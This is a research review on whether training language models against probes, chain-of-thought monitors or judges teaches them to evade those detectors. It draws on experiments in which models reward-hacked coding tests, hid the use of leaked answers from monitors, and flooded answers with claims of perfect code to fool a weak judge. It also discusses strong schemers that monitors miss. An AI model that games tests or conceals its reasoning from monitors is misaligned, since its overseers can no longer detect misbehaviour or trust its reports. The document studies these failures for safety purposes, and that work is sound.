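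The rewards explain the result at a 90% detection rate. A cheating answer earned 3.5 points and lost 3 if the detector flagged it, so it was worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt was worth about 1.25, after allowing for failures and false alarms. Training reinforced each cheating answer that escaped detection, but nothing in the text distinguished those answers from the nine in ten that were flagged, so training discouraged cheating overall. A real detector makes its mistakes on particular kinds of text, and once the model writes mostly those kinds, cheating is worth close to the full 3.5 points. Whether the model can learn which bad outputs a detector misses is therefore more important than how many it misses at the start.

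### Selection acts on texts

The calculations so far count outputs, which are texts, so they estimate how long text evasion takes. They give no estimate for activation evasion, in which the same text gets a lower score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, separate the two with an equation that biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. Let s be the trait, here the detector's score for an output. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability, and Δs the change in the score of the same output. Then the average score T changes by

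ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The covariance, called selection, comes from changes in how common each output is. The second part, called transmission, comes from changes in the scores of fixed outputs.

Suppose a model gives a good output with a score of 0.1 90% of the time and a bad output with a score of 0.8 the other 10%, so the average score is 0.17. After an update, the bad output has a probability of 5% and a score of 0.6, which lowers the average to 0.125. Selection accounts for 0.035 of the 0.045 fall, because the bad output became rarer, and transmission accounts for the other 0.01, because the bad output's score fell.

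Discovering a behavior and then reinforcing it is a form of selection, which requires variation. A batch may contain many different texts, but a model with given weights always produces the same activations for the same prompt and text. Training therefore has no sample of the same lie with better-hidden activations to discover and reinforce. When Soubki and colleagues simulated a policy with a fixed table of outputs, a trait that correlated with reward but appeared in none of the outputs could not grow.

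The critic replies that activations are also part of the policy. Activations cause the text, the text shapes later activations, and training reinforces whatever combination earns the most reward. This is true when activations change because the text changed, which is text evasion. For a fixed text, the reply holds only if transmission lowers the score, which the equation allows but does not predict. Transmission includes every change in a fixed output's score, so it covers both accidental drift from shared weights and the deliberate push from an attached score. Soubki and colleagues did not measure transmission in their language models. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, which kept Δs at zero.

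A test of whether score-only training reaches the same evasion more slowly therefore has to measure activations over a long run. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for 720 steps. Their best attached detectors kept cheating low for about the first 300 steps, and most of the attached runs failed later. With probe scores as rewards, cheating stayed near zero throughout in all three repetitions. If detached scores lead to the same failure, they take more than twice as long in this setting, though the experiment can't rule out that they take ten times as long. The strongest result in the critic's favour here is from Wong and colleagues, who report activation evasion from an ordinary reward penalty.

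### Training against monitors that read reasoning

The best evidence that evasion needs no gradient comes from a different kind of detector, one that monitors a model's chain of thought. This is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The detector is a second model that reads this text for signs of bad intent. Because it takes only text, no gradient passes from it to the model in training.

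Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used a chain-of-thought monitor in training at OpenAI. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, they trained a language model on coding tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without writing the required program. The monitor tried to detect this cheating from the model's chain of thought, and the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

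*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* reports a similar result in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and tests whether the hiding extends to new tasks. The experimenters used four sets of multiple-choice questions with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. They instructed the model to ignore the leak, but the reward favoured the answer the leak pointed to. A judge penalised reasoning that revealed the use of the leak. In each run, the experimenters trained on three sets and kept the fourth for testing, along with a set of medical questions in which agreeing with the user could cause harm. They repeated the training with four random seeds.

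On the training tasks, the models chose the leaked answer nearly every time, while the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same pattern appeared on the unseen tasks, including the medical one. However, the graphs show the clearest of the four runs, and the effect was weaker when the experimenters removed the tags that marked the leaked information. Without the tags, the effect carried over to two of the four held-out sets for Qwen3-8B. The experiment also rewarded the same behaviour that the judge penalized the model for revealing, so the result shows what training can teach when honesty lowers the reward, not how often this would happen in practice.

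Both experiments involve text evasion, since the chain of thought is text. The evasion was probably also easy to discover, because some of a model's samples will leave a confession out of the reasoning by chance. These results show that a detector can be evaded even when no gradient passes through it, but not that using its score as a reward leads to the same evasion as passing gradients through the detector.

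In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2026) found that training against a monitor that sees only the final output can also make the chain of thought less revealing, even though nothing penalizes the chain of thought itself. They propose two mechanisms. The same weights produce both texts, so a model that learns to write innocent-looking outputs may start to write innocent-looking reasoning too. The output also depends on the reasoning before it, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to outputs that pass, training reinforces that reasoning as well. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* includes runs that penalize only the summary after the reasoning, and the hiding again extended to tasks outside the training data.

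Training against a detector can therefore change something the detector doesn't take as input. Only the first mechanism, shared weights, has a counterpart for activations. The second works because the model samples the chain of thought token by token, and the update raises the probability of those tokens. A model doesn't sample its activations, so for a fixed text, a reward could alter them only through shared weights.

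Commercial training already includes detached penalties of this sort. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the large-scale training of a model for reasoning and long tasks such as software engineering. When the model's solution passed the automatic checks, a judge examined the final code for cheating, and a flagged solution lost its reward for correctness. The developers monitored the chain of thought but did not penalize it directly, which, if Drori and colleagues are right, reduces the pressure on it without removing it. They had to update the judge's instructions during the run as the model discovered new ways to cheat, which fits the critic's expectation that a model keeps finding gaps during long training. The updates also suggest a practical use for the delay, since developers can close a gap during the run if they notice it.

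### Whether evasion learned from rewards spreads further

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guesses that rewards do more damage than gradients, which goes beyond the claim that score-only training reaches the same evasion more slowly. The commenter suggests that evasion learned from a reward spreads to other detectors, and spreads further than evasion learned through gradients, but offers no experiment for either claim.

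Good evidence supports the first claim for detectors that read text. After training a model against a Qwen judge, Wong and colleagues tested three other developers' judges, none of them used in the training, on the model's cheating. The Qwen judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the others' fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. These figures come from three runs and have wide margins of error (12% to 48% for the smallest fall). The researchers add that the judges may have been too weak or poorly prompted, in which case they share weaknesses that a better judge would not have.

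The comparison with gradients is harder to support. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles with several kinds of probe penalty, then refitted the probe to measure how far its direction had turned. After 150 updates, it had turned about 58 degrees when gradients passed through the probe and 41 to 49 degrees in the other runs. Rewards from a probe on the current model and from a frozen copy were among those that changed the activations least. If a larger rotation disables more probes, this counts against the comment. But the run with gradients through the probe also used a larger penalty setting, and the angle of one direction is an imperfect guide to what happens to probes for other concepts.

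How far evasion spreads to other detectors probably depends less on the training route than on whether the evasion is in the text or in the activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of research on training with model internals, contrasts chain-of-thought monitors with probes. If training moves the incriminating reasoning out of the chain of thought, no monitor that reads only that text can recover it. A developer who has trained against one probe can still fit others, on different data or at different layers. On this account, how widely detection fails depends on what the detectors share, and a reward is worse only where it causes text evasion and the remaining detectors rely on the same text.

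### How visible text evasion is

Defenders of detached scores answer that text evasion is at least visible, because people can read the text but can't read thousands of activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* calls the examples found so far quite benign. A careful reader would notice most of the evasion in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where models justified cheating as good engineering, admitted to it openly after submitting it, or surrounded it with irrelevant text.

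The judge in Wong and colleagues' coding task could also read the text, and it missed the cheating. The researchers later used a language model to search the answers for features that correlated with these misses, and found several, such as printed test results and added explanations. Each correlation was weak. The strongest in their main results was −0.12, for comments in the code, and comments did not become more common in training with the judge. Some of the evasion was therefore easy to describe, but these features don't explain most of the misses.

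Some of the reasoning in *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* looked normal and still arrived at the leaked answer. The experimenters recognized the evasion because they knew which answers were wrong. On a task where nobody can check the answer, such reasoning would give a reader little evidence of evasion. Evasion in text is therefore easier to catch than evasion in activations when people can verify the result, or when the model hides its behaviour behind odd or excessive explanation. Visibility is a weak safeguard for work that is too long or difficult for people to check, which is where developers most need a detector.

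## The case that held-out detectors matter more than the route

When people can't check a model's work themselves, they depend on detectors, and they have least reason to trust a detector used in training. Starting from this problem, supporters of a third view think that any use of a detector's score favours behaviour the detector misses, whether the score serves as a loss, a reward or a filter. They care more about how hard training optimizes against the detector than about the route, and about whether the developer can check the result with a held-out detector, one that played no part in training or selection.

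### The most forbidden technique

The view's best-known slogan comes from *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a newsletter article about the chain-of-thought experiments of Baker and colleagues. In the article's terms, a model produces a final output X by some method M, and people examine M with a technique T, such as a chain-of-thought monitor or a probe. Mowshowitz's rule is to train on X and never on M or T, because people need T to find out when a model is misbehaving. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect.

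The rule also applies to scores that carry no gradients. Mowshowitz quotes a fable in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that blocks gradients, and Toad points out that selection pressure remains. Even fixing the training tasks can add selection pressure. If developers fix only the loopholes that a monitor has caught models using, the remaining loopholes are those whose use the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility, though they had found no evidence of it.

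Experiments by Baker and colleagues suggest that the amount of optimization matters. When optimization was light, adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward produced a more capable and better-behaved agent. The agent learned to hide its intent only later in the run. The detector and the route stayed the same throughout, so further training made the difference. But the experiments used only one route, so they cannot show whether another would have done better or worse.

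Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a less restrictive rule, which Yudelson (2026) quotes in *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against*. Developers need some test of what the model is really thinking that they don't train on, with the further condition that "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either". They can then make a decent case that the model hasn't learned to fool the test. Unlike Mowshowitz's rule, this one permits training on a probe or a chain-of-thought monitor, as long as a sufficiently different detector remains. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats the choice as how to divide the available detectors between training and evaluation. It adds that being held out is a matter of degree, because a detector can have some of the same failures as the ones used in training.

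### Rejecting whole models

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) uses probabilities to argue that a developer can act on a detector's verdict without ruining the detector. In the example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intended, and 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes.

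If the developer trains 1,000 models without using the test, 100 are aligned and 900 are misaligned. The test passes 90 of each, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds a penalty to the loss for failing the test, training can move each failing model to a nearby model that passes. Nearly all 1,000 models then pass, and a model that passes has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott describes the 10% as an intuition about what training would do.

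MacDermott's analogy is a search for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but putting the sentence on a poster and offering a prize will not work, because anyone can look up the translation beforehand.

Rejection also applies far less selection than training does. With 18% of models passing, the developer needs about 5.6 verdicts on average to find one that passes, compared with 102,400 in each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs. An evasion that occurs in one model in a million will almost never appear among six finished models, but training can build one up in small steps.

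Real developers apply stronger selection than this, because they use earlier scores to choose what to try next and usually want the highest score available. MacDermott accepts that this can overfit to a test, but thinks the problem is much smaller in practice than with training. Rejecting models that fail also doesn't fix the test's blind spots. The misaligned models that pass are 9% of the original 1,000 but 50% of the survivors.

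The argument depends heavily on its starting numbers. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Commenters also questioned the assumption that each idea has an independent chance of working, since alignment may be easy enough that many ideas work or so hard that almost none do.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. Each idea still has a 10% chance of working on average, but each failure is now evidence that none of them work.

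| Failures before the first pass | Chance it is aligned, independent ideas | Chance it is aligned, linked ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 6% |

A developer who keeps training models until one passes ends up with an aligned model 18% of the time, which is better than the 10% from training on the test but well below 50%. The developer should also stop trusting the procedure after several failures, but that is when a company that has paid for those runs will most want to accept a pass.

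### When training on the test is worthwhile

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that MacDermott holds the share of aligned models fixed. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

In MacDermott's example, the ratio in brackets is 9 and the starting odds are 1 to 9, which gives even odds. Training on the test can reduce the ratio to 1, which makes the test uninformative, but it can also raise the starting odds. If training made more than half of all models aligned, it would work better than rejection. According to the reply, this could happen if the test is hard to fake early in training, when the model is weak, and the values formed then persist.

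Rejecting models is also expensive. At the reply's hypothetical price of $10 billion per run, MacDermott's developer would spend an average of $56 billion to get one model that passes. The reply recommends using good tests on trial runs to learn which training ideas are bad, instead of picking again from the same list.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* divides possible models into three groups: aligned models, weak schemers (misaligned and sometimes caught by the monitor), and strong schemers (misaligned and never caught). Training removes the weak schemers, so the other two groups make up a larger share of the models that remain. If the initial shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and training does nothing else, aligned models rise to 86% and strong schemers to 14%. The developer is then more likely to have an aligned model, but also more likely to have a strong schemer, the most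 dangerous kind.

Training reduces the chance of a strong schemer only if it favours aligned models by a sufficient margin. Let A and W be the original shares of aligned models and weak schemers, and let R be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The condition is

R > 1 + W/A

Here R must exceed 1.5. If the monitor had caught twice as many models, so that 60% were weak schemers and 30% aligned, R would have to exceed 3. A monitor that catches scheming in many separately trained models is therefore a reason for more caution about training on it. Nobody knows how to measure R well, because strong schemers are by definition the models that the monitor misses.

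### Nanda's case for research

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* rejects the idea that some signals are forbidden in principle. Nanda argues that all training optimizes a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Most people accept this for a model's behaviour but object to it for the chain of thought and internals, and he sees no fundamental reason for the difference. He also doubts that developers would lose much by training on internals, because he knows of no lie detector he would trust to audit a model. He wants researchers to find out how much harder a probe is to break without gradients, and whether a new probe would work on a model trained against a fixed one.

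Nanda worries more about retraining the probe during the run, for example every 100 steps. If the developer trains against a fixed probe, they can probably fit a new one afterward. Training against each replacement in turn could select for activations that no probe can read. A commenter replied that if a new linear probe can follow the first change in a model's activations, probes can probably follow later changes too. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts much more optimization pressure on "the property of being probeable". In Kokotajlo's terms, retraining uses up the checks that a developer could have held out.

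*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces a comment in which Bronson Schoen replied that Nanda's comparison between signals leaves out the reason for treating them differently. Schoen argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the internals, but one who trains on the internals has no deeper signal to check. Nanda answered that internals can be checked in more than one way. If training breaks linear probes, nonlinear ones may still work, and so may probes for other concepts.

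Schoen and Nanda hold similar positions, since both allow training on some detectors if others keep working. They disagree about what to assume before anyone has tested which ones do. Schoen expects laboratories to adopt any useful method unless someone has shown that it causes evasion, and he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda thinks that other researchers could easily run such tests, and that discouraging the work would leave everyone relying on untested assumptions.

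The work of changing a large training system may not delay adoption for long. Nanda first called using internals to train the most advanced models a "massive pain". He then conceded that putting a probe's score in the reward would be much easier than passing gradients through the probe, and a commenter estimated that adding the score would take at most a few days. If so, laboratories are likely to try that route first, whether or not it is safer.

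### Detectors with shared blind spots

Several weak detectors together can be as reliable as one strong one, but only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose that 1% of models are aligned. Passing one test with MacDermott's 90% accuracy raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 8%, and passing three independent tests raises it to 88%. If the three tests always give the same result, passing all of them raises it only to about 8%.

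A held-out detector's mistakes must also stay independent while the model trains against something else. Yudelson tested this with Qwen3-8B on programming tasks where the model could cheat by writing code that only returned the expected answer. The six detectors were a weak judge and a strong one, each with and without access to the chain of thought, and two linear probes. Each run used one detector in the reward and kept the others for checking. The probe scores came from a frozen copy of the model, so they depended only on the text.

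Yudelson distinguishes two kinds of damage. A detector is evaded if it gives cheating answers lower scores than before, and degraded if it becomes worse at telling them from honest ones. An evaded detector that still ranks answers well needs only a new threshold, though the developer must have labelled examples from the new model to find it. Held-out detectors seemed more prone to evasion than to degradation, which is mildly encouraging.

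Training against the weak judges degraded the probes. Training against a probe degraded all the judges, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Both effects were larger than the slight decline most detectors showed in runs with no detector in the reward. But training against the strong judge, which the model rarely fooled, seemed to improve most of the other detectors. How similar two detectors look is therefore a poor guide to whether training against one will degrade the other.

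In one run against the weak judge, the model learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect, in both honest and cheating answers. The weak judge stopped rating anything as suspicious, while the strong judge rated honest answers as more suspicious than before, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810 when it could see the chain of thought. Both probes came to rate almost everything as suspicious and could no longer separate honest answers from cheating ones.

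The experiments cover one model and one task, with a few dozen runs and wide margins of error, so the size of each effect is uncertain. But they show that a detached score can damage a detector that had no part in training, and can do so through text alone. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, a summary of Drori and colleagues' work, reports spillover from outputs to the chain of thought in every environment they tested.

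### Verifying that a detector was held out

A developer can train on a detector's input by accident. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had seen models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and argued that this had done little harm. The graders' access had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and a general score for how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no difference, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage, because it rules out a very large effect. A smaller effect could still matter if it were concentrated in the rare cases that monitors are meant to catch.

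OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale used for current leading models does not appear to make their reasoning much harder to monitor. This is reassuring about ordinary training, but it doesn't show what would happen if developers added a detector to the reward.

Yudelson found that held-out detectors usually degrade gradually, so a developer who checks them several times during a run is more likely to notice the decline. But if the developer adjusts the training after each check, the detectors start to influence the model and are no longer held out. A developer can avoid this by using them only to stop a run, which is close to MacDermott's rejection of whole models.

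Commercial incentives also favour optimistic readings. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* pointed out that institutions benefit from declaring success, and that outsiders will find it harder to prove them wrong once training has made the most obvious detector useless. The commenter also doubted that researchers currently have enough unrelated monitors to use some in training and check the result with the others.

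These concerns returned in early 2026 over Goodfire, the interpretability company whose researchers developed the probe rewards that Prasad and colleagues used. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes using interpretability to predict what a model will learn from its data, then changing the training to control it. Critics in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* called this an instance of the most forbidden technique and asked whether the company was managing the risks it acknowledged. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers evaluate the model before such training and trust the later version no more than the earlier one. The training then can't distort the evaluation, but the evaluation gives no direct evidence about anything that went wrong afterwards.

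### Findings that would make the route matter

The route would matter if it changed how much safety a developer gains for each detector lost. *The future of aligning deep learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* argues that different ways of training on internals may reduce misalignment and interpretability at very different rates. To test this, researchers could train some models with attached scores and others with detached scores until both groups misbehave equally often, then count the held-out detectors that still work on each. A consistent difference would mean the route affects R, the factor that determines whether training against a monitor makes strong schemers less likely.

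MacDermott's assumption that failing models lie close to passing ones may also hold for only one of the two routes. The rotation argument implies that, when the detector is a probe, there are failing models close to passing ones, but only an attached score pushes the model directly towards them. If experiments confirmed that detached scores leave a given text's activations largely unchanged, the 10% estimate would be too pessimistic for a detached probe score, unless the model can easily find text that fools the probe.

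The route could also determine which detectors a developer should hold out. If attached scores mostly damage probes, a judge would be a good check. If detached scores mostly change the text, a new probe would be a better check than another judge, though Yudelson's results suggest that the new probe could fail too. Whether a check met Kokotajlo's requirement that it be unlike the training signal would then depend on how developers used the signal as well as what it measured. But if long runs with detached scores damaged the same held-out detectors as badly as attached scores did, the route would affect only how soon the damage appeared.

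## Experiments that use the same probe as a loss and as a reward

The most direct way to test whether the route affects detectors is to train the same model against the same probe twice, once with gradients through the score and once without, and then test the probe on fixed text. Fel and colleagues did this on two tasks. Ustaomeroglu and Qu made a similar comparison in coding, and *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) made a looser one. In all of these comparisons, the original probe worked better after training without gradients through the score than after training with them. But a developer whose probe stops working can often fit another, so the studies also have to show whether the model's activations still contain the information the probe detected.

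### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues rank detectors by how much of the original probe a developer has to change after training.

| Level | Detector used after training | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | Weights, type of probe, layer and model |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | Type of probe, layer and model |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | Layer and model |
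| 4 | A new probe at another layer | Model |
| 5 | A different model that takes the text as input | Nothing |

If only level 1 fails, the information is still in the activations, but the old weights no longer match it. If levels 1 to 3 all fail, none of the probes tried can find the concept at that layer, although it may reappear later in the network. A detector at level 5 takes only the text as input, so its success doesn't show that the trained model still represents the concept.

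The ranking leaves out one easy repair, moving the threshold, which is enough when training has lowered every score by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change AUROC, but it affects the number of alarms and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad examples the probe flags and the share of good examples it passes. A study that reports only alarms or balanced accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a probe needs a new threshold or new weights.

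### The original probe after each kind of training

Fel and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range that contained the target. The model could earn the full reward either by finding the exact target in a file that the instructions told it not to read, or by learning over many puzzles that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

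Without a detector, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The researchers then penalized each attempt with a probe at layer 19, fitted to distinguish forbidden file openings from permitted actions. One version passed gradients through the probe's score and another did not. A third took its scores from a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, whose weights never changed. All three versions, each run with three random seeds, nearly eliminated the forbidden behaviour within about ten updates, and the models ended up solving 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

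The researchers tested the original probe by running transcripts from before training through each trained model. By update 150, the probe's balanced accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance, in the version with gradients. It was between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other versions. A new linear probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every version.

By this point the model trained with gradients had stopped opening the file, so it was not hiding anything, but its probe still failed. A developer who judged the run by the model's behaviour would have had no reason to replace the probe. If later training had led the model to open the file again, the developer might then have missed it.

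The version with the separate scoring model differs from the others in more than gradient access, because the scoring model is larger and has its own probe. Drift from learning the task is a plausible explanation for the smaller fall in the versions without gradients.

The second experiment, on harmful requests, is a closer match because it uses the same probe as a loss and as a reward. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The test set was 1,000 stored answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of answers labeled harmful or safe. When Fel and colleagues trained the models with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while a new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. When they used the same probe as a reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed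 at 0.84 to 0.86. Training without any penalty for harm left it at 0.87. These figures come from one seed per setting.

The models trained with gradients changed their behaviour less than those trained on rewards, so a larger change in behaviour doesn't explain the greater damage to their probes. This also suggests that the gradients caused the damage. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a fully useful answer to a harmful request, the best models trained with gradients scored 0.16 and 0.19, down from about 0.7. The best models trained on rewards reached 0.01, and their original probes still worked.

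The second result comes from a control in which Fel and colleagues started with a loss that could affect the model only through its word probabilities, then added the gradient by also applying the probe's penalty to the model's own activations. With the addition, the original probe's AUROC was 0.15 lower on Mistral, at 0.67, and 0.10 lower on Llama, at 0.74. But the addition also increased the total penalty, so a stricter control would have added an equally strong penalty without that gradient.

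This study comes from Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues also work, and the company benefits from evidence that training with interpretability leaves monitors intact. The coding experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who are at Carnegie Mellon University, is a useful check from outside the company.

Before training, they prepared their detectors on about a thousand synthetic texts that another model had written to depict cheating or honest work. Their main detector is a small network that compresses the activations up to each token into 128 numbers, one of which is the score. It raises an alarm when at least 20 tokens in an answer score above 0.7. In the reward version, flagged tokens received a penalty, and heavily flagged answers lost their reward for passing the tests. In their test on stored answers, this detector kept working after training on rewards but failed after training on the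 attached score. The researchers say they don't know whether much longer training on rewards would also require updating the detector.

The comparison by Wehner and Fritz is weaker. They used one seed and a very small model, Gemma-3-1B, which they trained to be less toxic. In one arm, they trained the model to imitate 10,000 toxic comments and added a probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss, backpropagating through the probe. In the other, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used the probe to pick the least and most toxic of each five, then trained the model with DPO to prefer the least toxic. The arms therefore differ in their data and main objective as well as in gradient access.

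After training, the probe's AUROC was 0.942 in the first arm, compared with 0.974 after the same imitation without a penalty. In the DPO arm it was 0.977. These results fit the other studies, but the fall in the first arm is far smaller than in the harmful-request experiment. One reason may be that the penalty was weak. It could not exceed 1, whereas the loss for predicting the comments was about 3.5, and the probe scored only the average activation over a whole batch. The penalty also had little effect on behaviour. Toxic replies rose to 35 out of 100 with it and 38 out of 100 without it.

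Each of these comparisons covers at most 720 updates and a model of at most 20 billion parameters. They also involve few tasks, and Wong and colleagues report a different result for a detached penalty on cheating in code. The agreement among the comparisons is good evidence about what usually happens in short runs, but weaker evidence about training a leading commercial model.

### Shifted scores and lost rankings

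The findings are less consistent about what goes wrong inside a model when gradients pass through a probe. Libon and colleagues trained Llama against a fixed probe and found mostly a shift. The average scores of harmful and harmless text fell together until the harmful average crossed the threshold, while the two groups of activations remained separate. Wehner and Fritz suggest a similar explanation for their results, that training lowers all the scores but roughly preserves their order.

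A uniform shift in scores can't explain Fel and colleagues' results on harmful requests, although they used the same training data as Libon and colleagues and a probe at the same layer. Such a shift would have left the AUROC at 0.87. It fell to about 0.6, which means that many harmful answers came to score below safe ones. The form of the penalty may be part of the reason, because it applies only to tokens that score above −1 and so narrows the gap by pushing down high scores and leaving low ones alone. The two studies also tested the probe on different texts.

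The ranking got worse with longer training. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Moving the threshold would not have helped. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers.

Training against a probe at layer 19 also made the original probes at other layers less accurate, from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passes back through the earlier layers and changes them too. If a developer had held out a second probe at layer 12 as a check, it would probably have become less accurate as well. This counts against treating a probe at another layer as an independent detector, at least if the developer doesn't refit it.

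Long runs revealed another problem with using the training loss to measure success. The activations grew in length, and the training code did not apply the penalty to tokens whose activations were more than twice as long as normal. The loss could therefore fall because activations had passed that limit, regardless of what the model wrote.

How far the concept's direction turns is not a reliable measure of the damage. Fel and colleagues took the direction to be the difference of means, the average activation on harmful answers minus the average on safe ones. It turned by up to 62 degrees on Mistral and 58 on Llama when gradients passed through the probe. Under a frozen-copy reward, it turned by 50 degrees on Mistral, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

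The angle is a poor guide, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the difference of means and the probe's weights are both (1, 0), so harmful answers score 1 point higher on average. If training changes the difference to (1, 1.2), its direction turns by 50 degrees, but the gap in the probe's scores is still 1 because the second coordinate has zero weight. If training changes it to (0.64, 0.77) instead, the direction turns by the same 50 degrees, but the gap shrinks to 0.64 because the first coordinate is smaller.

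### Refitting the probe during training

If activations change so that a fixed probe no longer detects them, a developer can refit the probe during the run so that the penalty still applies. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests this in three versions of training, all of which pass gradients through the probe. In the first, the probe's weights stay fixed. In the second, the researchers continue fitting the probe after every model update, starting from its current weights. In the third, they discard the probe after every update and fit a new one from scratch.

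The results below are for a single linear probe. They give the average harm score, from 0 to 1, on 40 harmful requests not used in training. For each run, the researchers chose the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its original score on general tests.

| Probe during training | Harm, Mistral 7B | Harm, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
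| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| New after every update | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With the fixed probe, the loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with most harmful requests. With an updated probe, moving the activations lowered the loss only briefly, because the next probe detected them again. Writing less harmful text lowered the loss for longer. Over the 50 training steps, the updated probe's weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees as it adapted to the model.

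The lower harm scores do not always mean that the models had learned to behave well. At most 1% of the answers were explicit refusals, many were harmless reinterpretations of the request, and a large share were disrupted text, especially on Mistral. The method worked better for honesty. On a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe, the open model Qwen3-14B's rate of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% after training against a linear probe, and its answers remained coherent.

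The title's claim about keeping monitorability applies to new probes, at level 2. A linear probe that Libon and colleagues fitted from scratch after training had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 in all three versions, compared with 0.88 or 0.89 before training. When Fel and colleagues repeated the method with updates after every step, the original probe's AUROC in the selected models was only 0.64 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama. Updating the probe thus repaired the training signal but did not keep the original probe effective.

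Updating the probe matters much less when its score is used as a reward. Fel and colleagues compared two rewards, one from a direction refitted on the current model after every update and one from a fixed direction on a frozen copy. On Mistral, both reduced the main harm score to 0.01 and left the original probe with an AUROC of 0.84. On Llama, the original probe's AUROC was 0.85 with either reward. This fits the two-term argument, since a detached score doesn't push the activations past the probe.

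Nanda worried that repeated retraining would select for activations that no probe can read. Libon and colleagues found little sign of this in their runs, though these lasted only 50 steps. The one exception was that when they replaced the probe after every update, some later layers became harder for a new linear probe to read.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

A frozen copy is different from a fixed probe, which has constant weights but takes its input from the model in training. If f gives the activations for a text y and g is the probe, the two scores are

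current model: g(f(y; θ)), frozen copy: g(f(y; θ₀))

θ denotes the current weights and θ₀ the original weights. Only the first score can change while the text stays the same.

Suppose a cheating answer earns 1 point, an honest one earns 0.5, and the probe's score is subtracted as a penalty. At first the cheating answer scores 0.8 on the probe, so its reward is 0.2 and training discourages it. If unrelated changes to the weights happen to lower the probe's score on the current model to 0.3, the reward for cheating rises to 0.7 and training starts to reinforce it. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model instead, the same answer still scores 0.8 and its reward stays at 0.2. Changes to the trained model's activations therefore don't increase the reward for that answer, even if they occur by accident.

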